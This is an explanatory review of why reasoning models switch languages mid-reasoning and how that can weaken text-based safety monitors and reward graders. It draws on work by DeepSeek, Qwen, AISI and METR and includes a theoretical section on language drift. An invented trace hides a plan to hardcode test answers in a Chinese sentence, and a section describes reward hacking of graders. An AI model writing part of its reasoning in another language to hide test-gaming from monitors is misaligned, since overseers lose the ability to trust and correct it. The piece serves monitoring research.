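# Language switching as a way past text-based monitors and reward checks

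## What language switching is and why it matters to text-based checks

Language switching is when an AI language model changes from one human language to another partway through a task. It is easiest to see in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Given a question in English, a model sometimes starts its working in English, continues for a few sentences in Chinese, then returns to English and gives a correct answer in English. This could weaken developers' safety measures, because they use software to check models' text for misbehaviour and to assign rewards in training, and software that handles English well may handle Thai or Swahili badly or not at all.

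### The reasoning text and its readers

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why it is worth reading. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce the next piece of text. A longer calculation must go through the text itself, which serves as working memory. So on hard enough problems, some of the actual reasoning has to appear in the text, though not necessarily all of it. People's ability to follow this reasoning is less secure, because it depends on habits that models pick up from human writing early in their training. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy training on outcomes alone might stop encouraging legible text.

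A monitor is a program or model that reads another model's text to flag misbehaviour. The chain of thought is useful to monitor because models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written something as blunt as "Let's hack" there. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this text as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) define monitorability as how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour from the evidence it leaves. In AISI's pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that several of the properties monitorability depends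 on are weakening in new models (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

A grader is a program or model whose score becomes the reward in training. Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose final answers a program can check, and training makes whatever text preceded a correct answer more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models, gives a simple example. A rule compares the model's final answer with the known one for mathematics, and a compiler runs the program against test cases for code. A second reward, weighted equally, is for correct formatting, and DeepSeek deliberately put no other constraint on the reasoning.

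GRPO, the algorithm that turns these scores into a training signal, compares each answer with others to the same question. The model writes G answers (16 in DeepSeek's runs), these earn rewards r₁ to r_G, and answer i receives the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, leaving formatting aside, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the text in the correct answers, including the reasoning, and lowers the probability of the text in the wrong ones. The calculation ignores language, so a correct answer earns as much after half-Chinese reasoning as after English reasoning. Only a small penalty for moving away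 from a reference copy of the model discourages changes in how it writes, and DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps.

### What a switch looks like

Here is an invented chain of thought. The task, written in English, is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers.

> The function fails on lists of even length, so I need to average the two middle values. 不过测试只检查三个固定的输入,我可以直接把这三个答案写进代码,不用真的计算中位数。 That passes all three tests. Now add a short description and finish.

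The Chinese sentence translates as "But the tests check only three fixed inputs; I can write those three answers straight into the code, without really computing the median." It is the only sentence that reveals the cheat, which makes the example convenient but not typical, since most recorded language mixing is harmless mathematical or logical reasoning.

Language mixing is the use of more than one human language within a single chain of thought or answer. A passage that moves into Chinese and then out of it contains two language switches. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) places a switch at the first word in the new language and ignores formulas, so a Chinese paragraph with an equation in Latin letters contains no switches. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) instead counts reasoning steps with any text in a language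 other than the prompt's. By that definition, reasoning entirely in English about an Arabic question counts as mixing, although the reasoning never switches languages. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### The first reports

On 27 November 2024, Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, noted the release of a new reasoning model from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. Qwen listed language mixing first among the model's limitations, but the team seems to have been unsure how to interpret it. In one early version of the list, Qwen warned only of mixed languages in responses. In a revision, it added that the mixing "reflects the model's broad knowledge base" and could hurt coherence. Qwen's shorter *QwQ-32B-Preview* model card omits that explanation and keeps only the warning about unexpected switches and loss of clarity.

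DeepSeek described the same behaviour in January 2025, in a cleaner case because DeepSeek-R1-Zero never imitated worked solutions. It began as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and went straight to reinforcement learning. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and occasionally combined English and Chinese. Since nobody had shown the model how to reason, the mixing must have come from the base model, the reward process or both. In the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point to the base model, which had learned from several languages, mainly English and Chinese. They add that R1, the finished model, might reason and reply in English when asked a question in another language.

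Users of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, noticed something similar that month. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm Think in Chinese* collected their posts, including one from a user who had exchanged more than five messages with the model without a word of Chinese. In an article on possible causes, TechSpot quoted Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, who doubted that a model has any notion of separate languages ("It's all just text to it"). It also quoted a commentator who brought up the outside firms that label training data for AI companies.

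There is still no agreed explanation for why models mix languages. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) describes the mechanisms as poorly understood, with some researchers treating mixing as a fault and others trying to use it. The behaviour has continued in later models. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models keep to a requested language less well as tasks get harder.

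### What a check needs in order to read another language

How much a language switch matters depends on the type of check. The simplest is a lexical check, a monitor or grader that looks for listed words or patterns. If "hardcode" and "cheat" are on the list, the check finds nothing in the median example, because the English sentences are innocuous and the Chinese one matches no entry. Covering Chinese requires a Chinese list, written by someone who knows how people would describe hardcoding or cheating in that language, and every further language needs its own list.

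Language identification is unreliable on text that switches languages, which weakens the obvious fix of identifying the language first and then applying the matching list. Wang and colleagues ran a standard tool, fastText, on each line of reasoning traces and labeled a line "unknown" when the tool's confidence was below 0.5. Those lines usually mixed several languages or consisted mostly of symbols.

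Language switching does not affect some pattern checks. DeepSeek's rule for mathematics, for example, checks only the final number, so the language of the working makes no difference. But such a rule does not check the reasoning, so it cannot distinguish an honest solution from a lucky or dishonest one.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a list. The usual example is a guardrail, which labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. DeepSeek trained one as a grader, using 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". A classifier doesn't necessarily need examples in every language. If the model underneath it represents a Chinese sentence and its English translation in much the same way, what it learns from English examples can carry over to Chinese, though how far has to be tested. It is likely to do worst in a low-resource language, one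 with little text available for training models, because there are likely to be few labelled examples and the underlying model is likely to know less of the language. A classifier that does well on Chinese and on English may still fail on a paragraph that mixes them if each of its training examples was in only one language.

The remaining kind of check is a language model that reads the text. A developer gives it the text and an instruction such as "report any attempt to pass the tests without solving the task". The model needs no list or labelled examples, but it must know the language well enough to follow an argument, connect the Chinese sentence with the English around it, and apply an English instruction to content that is not English. A leading model should find the median example easy. Low-resource languages and weaker models are more of a concern, and Korbak and colleagues note that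 earlier work mostly used less capable models as monitors.

### The invariance gap

A check is language-invariant if it gives the same verdict on the same content in any language. Measuring how far a real check falls short requires both its catch rate (the share of bad cases it catches) and its false-alarm rate in each language. Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the developer picks. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also sets off more false alarms, so the catch rate alone can mislead. AISI, for example, looked at both kinds of error in a monitor for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and used cheating examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed.

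Let α be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. Let C_L(α) be the share of bad cases the check catches in language L when the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of α in that language. For the same cases in English and in L, the invariance gap is

$$\Delta_L(\alpha) = C_{\text{English}}(\alpha) - C_L(\alpha)$$

Suppose a developer tests a monitor on 200 bad traces and 1,000 harmless ones, each in English and in a faithful Thai translation, and will accept false alarms on 2% of the harmless traces, or 20, in each language. (The numbers are invented.) In English, a threshold of 0.70 stays within that limit and catches 180 of the bad traces, or 90%. In Thai, the same threshold catches 170, or 85%, but it also flags 150 of the harmless traces, so the monitor is largely reacting to Thai rather than to misbehaviour. Raising the Thai threshold to 0.88 brings false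 alarms back down to 20, but the monitor then catches only 124 of the bad traces, or 62%. Within the 2% limit, the monitor's catch rate is therefore 28 percentage points lower in Thai than in English, compared with 5 points lower when both languages use the 0.70 threshold.

A gap of zero does not guarantee true invariance, because a monitor could catch 180 traces in each language without catching the same 180. Bad translations also distort the gap, usually in a direction that is hard to predict. For reasoning models, L can also be a mixture of languages, such as the same traces with every third sentence in Thai, which is closer to what these models write. Mixtures are harder for developers to handle, because they can hardly set a separate threshold for each language when one trace contains two.

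### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In the first reports, a model mixed languages in its reasoning, though nobody was trying to evade a check. A monitor might still miss a passage because it handles that language poorly. Wang and colleagues found that the mixing occurs mainly in the reasoning, while final answers tend to stay in the language of the question. Someone who reads only the answers may therefore never learn that the reasoning monitor is receiving mixed-language text.

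When a grader supplies the reward, training can find its blind spots and reinforce whatever text exploits them. This doesn't happen with a monitor that plays no part in training. *RH-Detect* (2026) describes how models can exploit imperfect signals to earn a high measured reward without completing the intended task, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training.

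*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a problem with M-Thinker, an earlier training method that rewarded a model for reasoning in a target language. An off-the-shelf detector made a yes-or-no check of the whole response's language, and a stronger model judged the quality of the reasoning. The resulting text was often poor, with enough of the target language to pass the detector but frequent Chinese and English words mixed in.

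A user may also write in a language that the safeguards handle badly. This may be someone probing for weaknesses or a Swahili speaker with an ordinary question. In either case the user chooses the language, and the model need not mix languages. Developers test for this. Guo and colleagues, for example, mention an assessment of R1's safety across several languages. Such tests can show roughly how well a safeguard works in a given language, but not that a model would come to exploit a weakness on its own. Showing that takes evidence from the model's own reasoning or from training.

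### Explanations and remedies

Models may switch languages because they reason better in some languages or in a blend of them, and training on correct answers reinforces the habit. Switching may also be unplanned language drift, a gradual movement of reasoning text away from ordinary language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that RLVR cannot limit this drift without also limiting reward. The explanation of most concern for safety is that optimisation favours other languages because they get past checks, just as it led to a way round M-Thinker's detector. Developers can keep the model to one language, for instance with a language consistency reward, which is extra reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Or they can let the model switch freely and build monitors and graders that work in every language.

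## The view that models switch languages because it helps them reason

On this view, a model switches languages while reasoning because the other language suits the next step better, answers with these switches are correct more often, and training on correct answers therefore makes switching more common. If so, developers who suppress switching should lose some accuracy, and more training of the same kind should produce more switching. The fullest case for this view is in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, in which Yihao Li and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania studied models that are strong in both English and Chinese.

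### What a second language could offer

Li and colleagues read the maths solutions of QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that Qwen released with a warning about language mixing, and found that the most common kind of switch was a short phrase in the middle of a sentence. In one Chinese solution, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "undefined" takes one token while each of the two Chinese alternatives takes two. The English word is also less ambiguous, since one Chinese term can mean "meaningless" and the other can imply that nobody has defined the thing yet.

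Other switches brought in technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity", or stock phrases such as "Final Answer", which may be left over from training examples. The model also sometimes changed language completely when it got stuck, mostly on hard problems. It often failed to solve them anyway, so these switches seem more like a result of the model's difficulty than a way to overcome it.

Across a wider range of languages, a lot of switching is translation. For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Eleanor Lin and David Jurgens collected about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models in 18 languages. The models often translated parts of the question into a language with more training data, or quoted the question's original wording while reasoning in another language. People do the same when they are asked a question in a language other than their most fluent one.

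### Harder problems, more mixing

If switching helps, it should be more common on hard problems. Wang and colleagues tested this with a measure of how evenly reasoning spreads over languages. They split each reasoning trace into lines, identified the language of each line, and averaged the shares over all the traces in a dataset. If language ℓ has share p_ℓ, the mixing entropy is

$$H = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

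Reasoning in a single language scores 0. Reasoning that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French scores about 1.03 with natural logarithms, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three languages.

Their main test used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. The puzzles had two to eight characters and came in six languages. Across twelve models, entropy mostly rose with the number of characters. It also rose with school level. For a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, it was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics.

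The measure uses averaged shares, so a dataset in which half the traces are wholly English and half wholly French would score high without a single language switch. Mathematical traces are also full of symbols, which language detectors handle badly, so part of the rise across school levels may be noise. Longer reasoning gives more opportunities to switch, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues divided by length and still found slightly more switching in longer solutions.

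Wang and colleagues suggest that final answers mostly stay in the user's language because developers train the answer directly, with examples or rewards that favour that language, but do not constrain the reasoning. This is plausible and fits how RLVR works, although they did not test it by changing the training.

### Mixing before and after RLVR

Li and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition-style maths problems, in Chinese and in English. With Chinese prompts, the Qwen base model switched languages on 14.8% of problems. The version then trained on human-approved answers switched on 8.8%, which makes sense, because people mostly write and prefer answers in one language. QwQ-32B-Preview, which was also trained with RLVR, switched on 77.4%, averaging 7.2 switches per problem. The later QwQ-32B switched on 29.2%.

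DeepSeek's models fit this explanation less well. R1-Zero switched languages in only 10.9% of the Chinese problems, although it should show the effect most clearly because RLVR was its only training after the base model. That is barely more than the 8.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no RLVR of this kind. R1 switched in 27.1% despite a language consistency reward. Li and colleagues suggest that always sampling the most likely next token may have hidden some of R1-Zero's switching. They also call their claim about RLVR preliminary, because the finished models differ in more than one stage of training.

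None of the RLVR models switched languages on more than 0.6% of problems posed in English, and nearly all the switching was towards English. If mixing English and Chinese were better for mathematics in general, the models should also have used some Chinese on the English problems.

### How training can reinforce a habit that no rule mentions

GRPO provides a simple mechanism for the increase. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question, four in mixed languages and four in a single language. Three of the mixed-language answers and one of the single-language answers are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.

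The eight rewards add up to 4, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is exactly 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer has −1. Averaged over each kind of answer, this gives

$$\text{mixed: } \frac{1+1+1-1}{4} = +0.5 \qquad \text{one language: } \frac{1-1-1-1}{4} = -0.5$$

The update raises the probability of the text in three of the mixed answers and lowers it in one, while for the single-language answers it raises one and lowers three. The model therefore becomes more likely to mix languages, even though no rule concerns language. This effect stops once all eight answers mix, because the advantages within a group always average zero.

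Li and colleagues looked for this in a real run by giving English maths problems to checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model saved at successive points in GRPO training.

| Training step | Answers that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
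| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | no such answers |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.69 | no such answers |

The results fit the mechanism up to step 800. Mixed answers scored higher, and their share rose from a quarter to nearly three quarters, with a dip at step 600. At step 1,200 single-language answers scored higher, which should have reduced mixing, but by step 1,800 every answer was mixed.

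The samples were probably small. Every share in the results is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 answers per checkpoint or a small multiple of that, so the reversal at step 1,200 may rest on about nine single-language answers. The scores also seem to be pooled over all the problems, since both kinds of answer are measured against the same average at each checkpoint, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question. A pooled comparison could favour mixed answers because the model mixed more on easier problems, although models usually mix more on harder ones.

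### Does mixing earn the reward, or just accompany it?

Even a perfect match with the mechanism would not show that mixing languages caused the correct answers. If each correct mixed answer in the eight-answer example also included a double-check of its result, and that check made it correct, GRPO would still reinforce the mixing, because it raises the probability of all the text in a successful answer.

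Training can even amplify a habit when the rewards carry no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR graders, describes experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One explanation is that training strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how this might work. GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability in proportion to its current probability, so common habits have more room to grow than rare ones. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

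Researchers dispute this explanation. Some think the model had already seen the test problems, and the gains mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models. The explanation also fits poorly with the run in the table, where three quarters of answers used a single language at the start, so strengthening the most common habit should have reduced mixing. Still, it means that a habit may spread during RLVR without helping the model.

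The better test is to change the language and measure accuracy. Li and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking all English words while it answered Chinese prompts. On the 500 problems in MATH500, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 90.6%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017). On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. The model had probably been trained on far more questions of that kind in Chinese, so its learned tendency to switch to English lowered its accuracy on them.

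This is the strongest result for the view, but it has an obvious alternative explanation, which Li and colleagues acknowledge. Blocking a word forces the model to use its next most likely word, which could hurt performance whatever the language. A good control would block equally likely words in the same language, equally often, and compare the drops in performance.

### Predicting which switches help

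Li and colleagues also tried to separate helpful switches from harmful ones. They took points where QwQ-32B-Preview had switched languages, or nearly had, and generated the rest of the solution both with and without the switch. They labelled a switch beneficial if only the version with it reached the correct answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral otherwise. Of the roughly 12,000 switches they labelled on MATH500, about 80% were neutral, 11% beneficial and 9% harmful.

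They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the label. Its inputs also included the direction of the switch, whether the switch was natural or forced, and the model's uncertainty between the two languages. During generation, they used the probe to block switches it classified as harmful and to force switches it classified as beneficial. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the entrance exam questions, averaged over five random divisions of the data. About two thirds of the interventions on the exam questions pushed the model towards English, so the probe was not just restoring Chinese.

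The gains are small in absolute terms. If a fifth of the problems were held out for testing, as in the probe's training setup, 1.62 points is between one and two problems out of 100, and 2.92 points is less than one problem out of about 24. On the exam questions, the probe's score for telling beneficial switches from harmful ones was indistinguishable from zero (0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040), so the gain there is hard to credit to well-chosen switches. The labels, which are more informative than the probe, suggest that most individual switches make no difference to the answer and that the rest help only somewhat more often than they hurt, about 1.1 times as often on MATH500 and 1.4 times as often on the exam questions.

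### A blend of languages or just a stronger one

"Mixing helps" could mean that two languages together work better than either alone, or that the model does better in English and mixes languages because it is moving toward English. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who restricted the reasoning to particular scripts, such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters (Han), and left the final answer unrestricted. The table gives the percentage of logic puzzles solved, averaged over three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

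| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 | 57 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 | 45 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 | 82 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 | 71 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 | 66 |

On Hindi puzzles, the models scored 5% when restricted to the Hindi script and 59% when restricted to the Latin script. They did not need to mix scripts, since Latin alone beat free choice by 24 points and adding Chinese characters brought no further gain. Scores on English and Chinese puzzles fell by about one point when the models had to keep to the native script, which suggests that blocking words does not always do much damage. The 5.6-point loss on MATH500 may have more to do with the usefulness of English technical terms in mathematics, or with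 QwQ-32B-Preview's unusually heavy mixing.

In one notable exception, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 81% of Arabic puzzles when it could use Arabic and Chinese characters together, compared with 37% in Arabic script alone and 45% in Chinese alone. The two other models showed no comparable gain. Restricting script is also a coarse way to control language, since a model limited to the Latin alphabet can still mix English with French or Spanish.

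In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Muhammad Ali Shafique and Kelly Marchisio told a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to think and answer in Swahili. On school-level maths, it did so about 90% of the time and got 4.5% of the problems right. On harder, university-level problems, it abandoned Swahili almost entirely, and accuracy rose to 35.7%. The same pattern appeared with Telugu, where accuracy rose from 22.9% to 41.9%. Accuracy normally falls as problems get harder, so switching to a stronger language must have helped a great deal.

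Wang and colleagues found a matching pattern inside the models. They translated the activations at each layer into the nearest token and recorded its script. On Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated nearly all the layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. As puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the written reasoning. Two rising trends will correlate easily across only seven difficulty levels, but the result fits a model that works mostly in English-like terms, with more of this appearing in its written reasoning when the task is demanding.

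### Training models to mix, or to choose

If mixing languages helps a model reason better than either language alone, models trained to mix them should score higher. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of each of two small models on Korean questions. One version reasoned in English, one in Korean, and one in English with names, quotations and key terms kept in Korean. Each model was tested on three benchmarks, and the mixed version scored highest in five of the six comparisons. On a maths test, one model scored 55.8 with mixed reasoning, 48.1 with English and 25.6 with Korean. The exception was the other model's maths score, where the English version led by 3 points.

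This is better evidence of cause than anything from RLVR runs, because the researchers decided which models would mix languages. But they evaluated each model only once, and they designed the mixing to avoid mistranslating the question, so models that start mixing on their own may not do it as well.

The closest thing to a replication in 2026 is the larger second half of *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, which covers more than 80,000 responses. Lin and Jurgens adjusted for differences between models, languages and questions, so that easy questions or strong models would not make mixing look more helpful than it was. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the reasoning was mostly in English as when it was mostly in the prompt's language. Among responses that mixed languages, a more even balance of languages and accurate word choice were associated with correct answers,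 while frequent switching back and forth was associated with wrong ones. This partly supports Li and colleagues, but the finding on frequent switching is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that more mixing is better.

Lin and Jurgens also fine-tuned three models in several ways. Training on examples of mixed-language reasoning hardly changed how the models switched languages, but training on plain translation did, and it raised accuracy in low-resource languages by 1.7 points. The gain seems to come from being able to translate the question accurately into a stronger language.

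Reinforcement learning does not always lead to more language mixing. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version of GRPO that sampled answers in several languages. The reward covered correctness and format but not language. When the language was left open, the model at first answered Thai questions in Chinese (59%) or Thai (41%). After three passes through the training data, it answered 99.7% of them in English, apart from some leftover terms. It still averaged 70.6% on English tests, against 66.8% for a model whose reinforcement learning was only in English.

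Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpLang*, saw a similar return to English after rewarding a model for trying different languages early in training. They suggest that trying other languages might help because it finds solutions that repeated attempts in English miss, which training can then teach the model to reach in English. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate on MATH500 in other languages than in English (75.7% against 79.4%), but one attempt in each of twelve other languages solved more of the problems at least once than twelve attempts in English (93.4% against 91.6%). Some of this advantage may be an artefact of the 4,096-token cap on answers, since the English answers were longer.

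Reward therefore seems to favour whichever way of writing works best for a given model on a given set of problems, which may or may not be a mixture. It can also discard a useful way of writing. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR moved Qwen2.5-Math models almost entirely from code-style reasoning to prose. Scores rose on tests where prose had worked better from the start and fell on one where code had worked better. QwQ-32B-Preview's habit of switching to English, which helped on MATH500 and hurt on the entrance exam, looks like the same kind of overgeneralisation.

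### Whether the benefit survives in larger models

The experiments that change a model's language or train it to mix languages all use open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, many of them much smaller. Such models are the most likely to reason well in English but poorly in Hindi or Swahili. If switching helps mainly by letting a model avoid a language it reasons poorly in, the benefit should shrink as models become equally capable in all languages.

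In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such a decline. They trained models to pick a reasoning language for each question and counted how often a change of language corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. On grade-school maths in ten languages, the net benefit fell steadily as model size rose from 4 billion to 14 billion and then 32 billion parameters. The standard deviation in accuracy between languages also fell, from 17 points to 7 and then to 5. On harder competition problems, the benefit was small at every size.

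On questions about local customs and food, however, the benefit of reasoning in the associated language did not shrink as models got larger. The models recalled fewer cultural facts in that language but got more of them right. A large model could therefore still benefit from switching languages for some questions, even if it reasons equally well in every language.

Ye and colleagues found that mixing languages within a single chain of thought was associated with slightly better results. On the competition problems, responses that mixed more than the original model's had a net benefit of 0.85% of all samples, compared with 0.11% for those that mixed less. Differences this small would give training little to reinforce, and they are again only correlations.

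Size alone does not determine which language a model reasons in. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compared the languages that several large open models used to reason on a test of regional knowledge. Qwen-3-32B and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever the language of the question. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model from the same family as Qwen-3-32B, always reasoned in the language of the question.

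## The view that switching is unplanned drift

A model might write a Chinese word in the middle of English reasoning because nothing in its training discouraged it. Outcome-based training rewards only the final answer, so over many updates the reasoning could drift from ordinary prose in vocabulary, grammar, word meanings and sometimes language. On the simplest version of this view, most switches are useless, and developers could remove them without losing accuracy. The main theoretical paper on drift reaches the opposite conclusion about accuracy in its last theorem.

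Language models drifted in this way before reasoning models existed. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play a game in which one player describes an item and another has to identify it. The models got better at the game while some of their words changed meaning.

### How a useless habit can move

Take again the GRPO example in which 4 of 16 answers are correct, with advantages of +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Suppose that one of the 16 contains a stray Russian word with no bearing on the mathematics. The chance that this answer is correct is 1 in 4, so its expected advantage is

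$$0.25 \times 1.73 - 0.75 \times 0.58 \approx 0$$

Training has no effect on the word on average, but on any particular question it makes the word either more or less likely, and nothing later corrects the change. Chance is about as likely to make a rare habit rarer as to make it more common, so it is a better explanation for one model's oddities than for an increase across many models. A stray word can also spread because it happens to occur in the same answers as something useful, like the double-check in the earlier example.

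The model's initial training to imitate human writing and the penalty for moving away from a reference copy both limit how far its text can drift. But DeepSeek kept renewing that copy, so the penalty limited how far the model could move between renewals, not how far it could move in total.

### Measuring distance from human language

Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University turned the argument into mathematics in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, published in October 2026. They treat a model π as a set of probabilities for each pair of reasoning text z and answer y, given a prompt x. P stands for the corresponding probabilities in human language. Language drift is then

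$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over prompts, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to write what people would have written. Nobody can calculate it for a real model because P is unknown.

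Suppose people would reason about some problem in plain English 99% of the time and in a private shorthand 1% of the time. A model that uses each half the time has a drift of 0.64. If it uses English only 1% of the time, its drift is 4.5, and if it uses English one time in a million, 13.6. Drift rises without limit as the model's use of English approaches zero. But a model can use the shorthand half the time and keep its drift low, as long as it still often writes English.

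The proofs assume a simplified version of training. The vocabulary and the length of texts are finite, and both people and models give every possible text some probability. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A training run is a series of checkpoints, and the proofs don't depend on how the model gets from one to the next. In RLVR, expected reward never falls from one checkpoint to the next. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked examples, its mismatch with those examples never rises.

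### Why outcome rewards set no limit

The first theorem is that, for any starting model and any set of tasks, there are RLVR runs with drift as large as one likes. To prove it, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model π* that always answers correctly, but only after writing the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. They blend it with the starting model π₀:

$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

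The blend earns at least as much reward as π₀, so a jump from π₀ to the blend counts as an RLVR run under their definition. In the blend, every text except the strange one has 1/(n+1) of its probability under π₀, which adds about ln(n+1) to the drift. If the starting model gets 40% of questions right, a blend with n = 9 gets 94% right and adds about 2.3 to the drift. With n = 999, it gets 99.94% right and adds about 6.9. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the drift has no upper limit.

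The theorem shows only that drift is possible, not that it is likely. Real training takes small steps from a model that already writes more or less like a person, and it could raise reward without approaching π*. Sullivan and Koller accept this. They cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model, which they note seems to count against drift.

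Supervised fine-tuning does limit drift, according to the paper's second theorem. The worked examples include reasoning as well as answers, so a model that writes strange reasoning matches them less well. The model's mismatch with the examples can't rise above its starting value, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language, so drift has a finite bound.

But the bound may be too large to matter. It grows with the ratio of how likely people are to write a text to how likely that text is to appear among the examples, taken for whichever possible text makes the ratio highest. For texts of several hundred words, that ratio could be extremely large. The bound also depends on what the examples look like, so a developer who fine-tunes a new model on an older model's half-legible reasoning should expect the new model's reasoning to be half-legible too.

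### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The third theorem has the most serious implications for monitoring. For every limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher expected reward R:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\varepsilon} R(\pi)$$

The proof starts with the best possible model, which always gives the right answer and so gives wrong answers a probability of zero. Because people sometimes give wrong answers, this model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into any model with finite drift increases the reward. If the original model was already the best within its drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

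Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on frontier tasks. Their theorem does not support a claim that strong, because its definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning.

A model drifts just by being right more often than people. Suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and that before each answer, right or wrong, the model writes exactly what a person giving that answer would have written.

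| Model's share of right answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| 70%, the same as people | 0 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.78 |
| 99.99% | 2.15 |
| 100% | infinite |

Drift rises with reward, as the theorem requires, but every line of the reasoning is ordinary human prose and would be easy to monitor.

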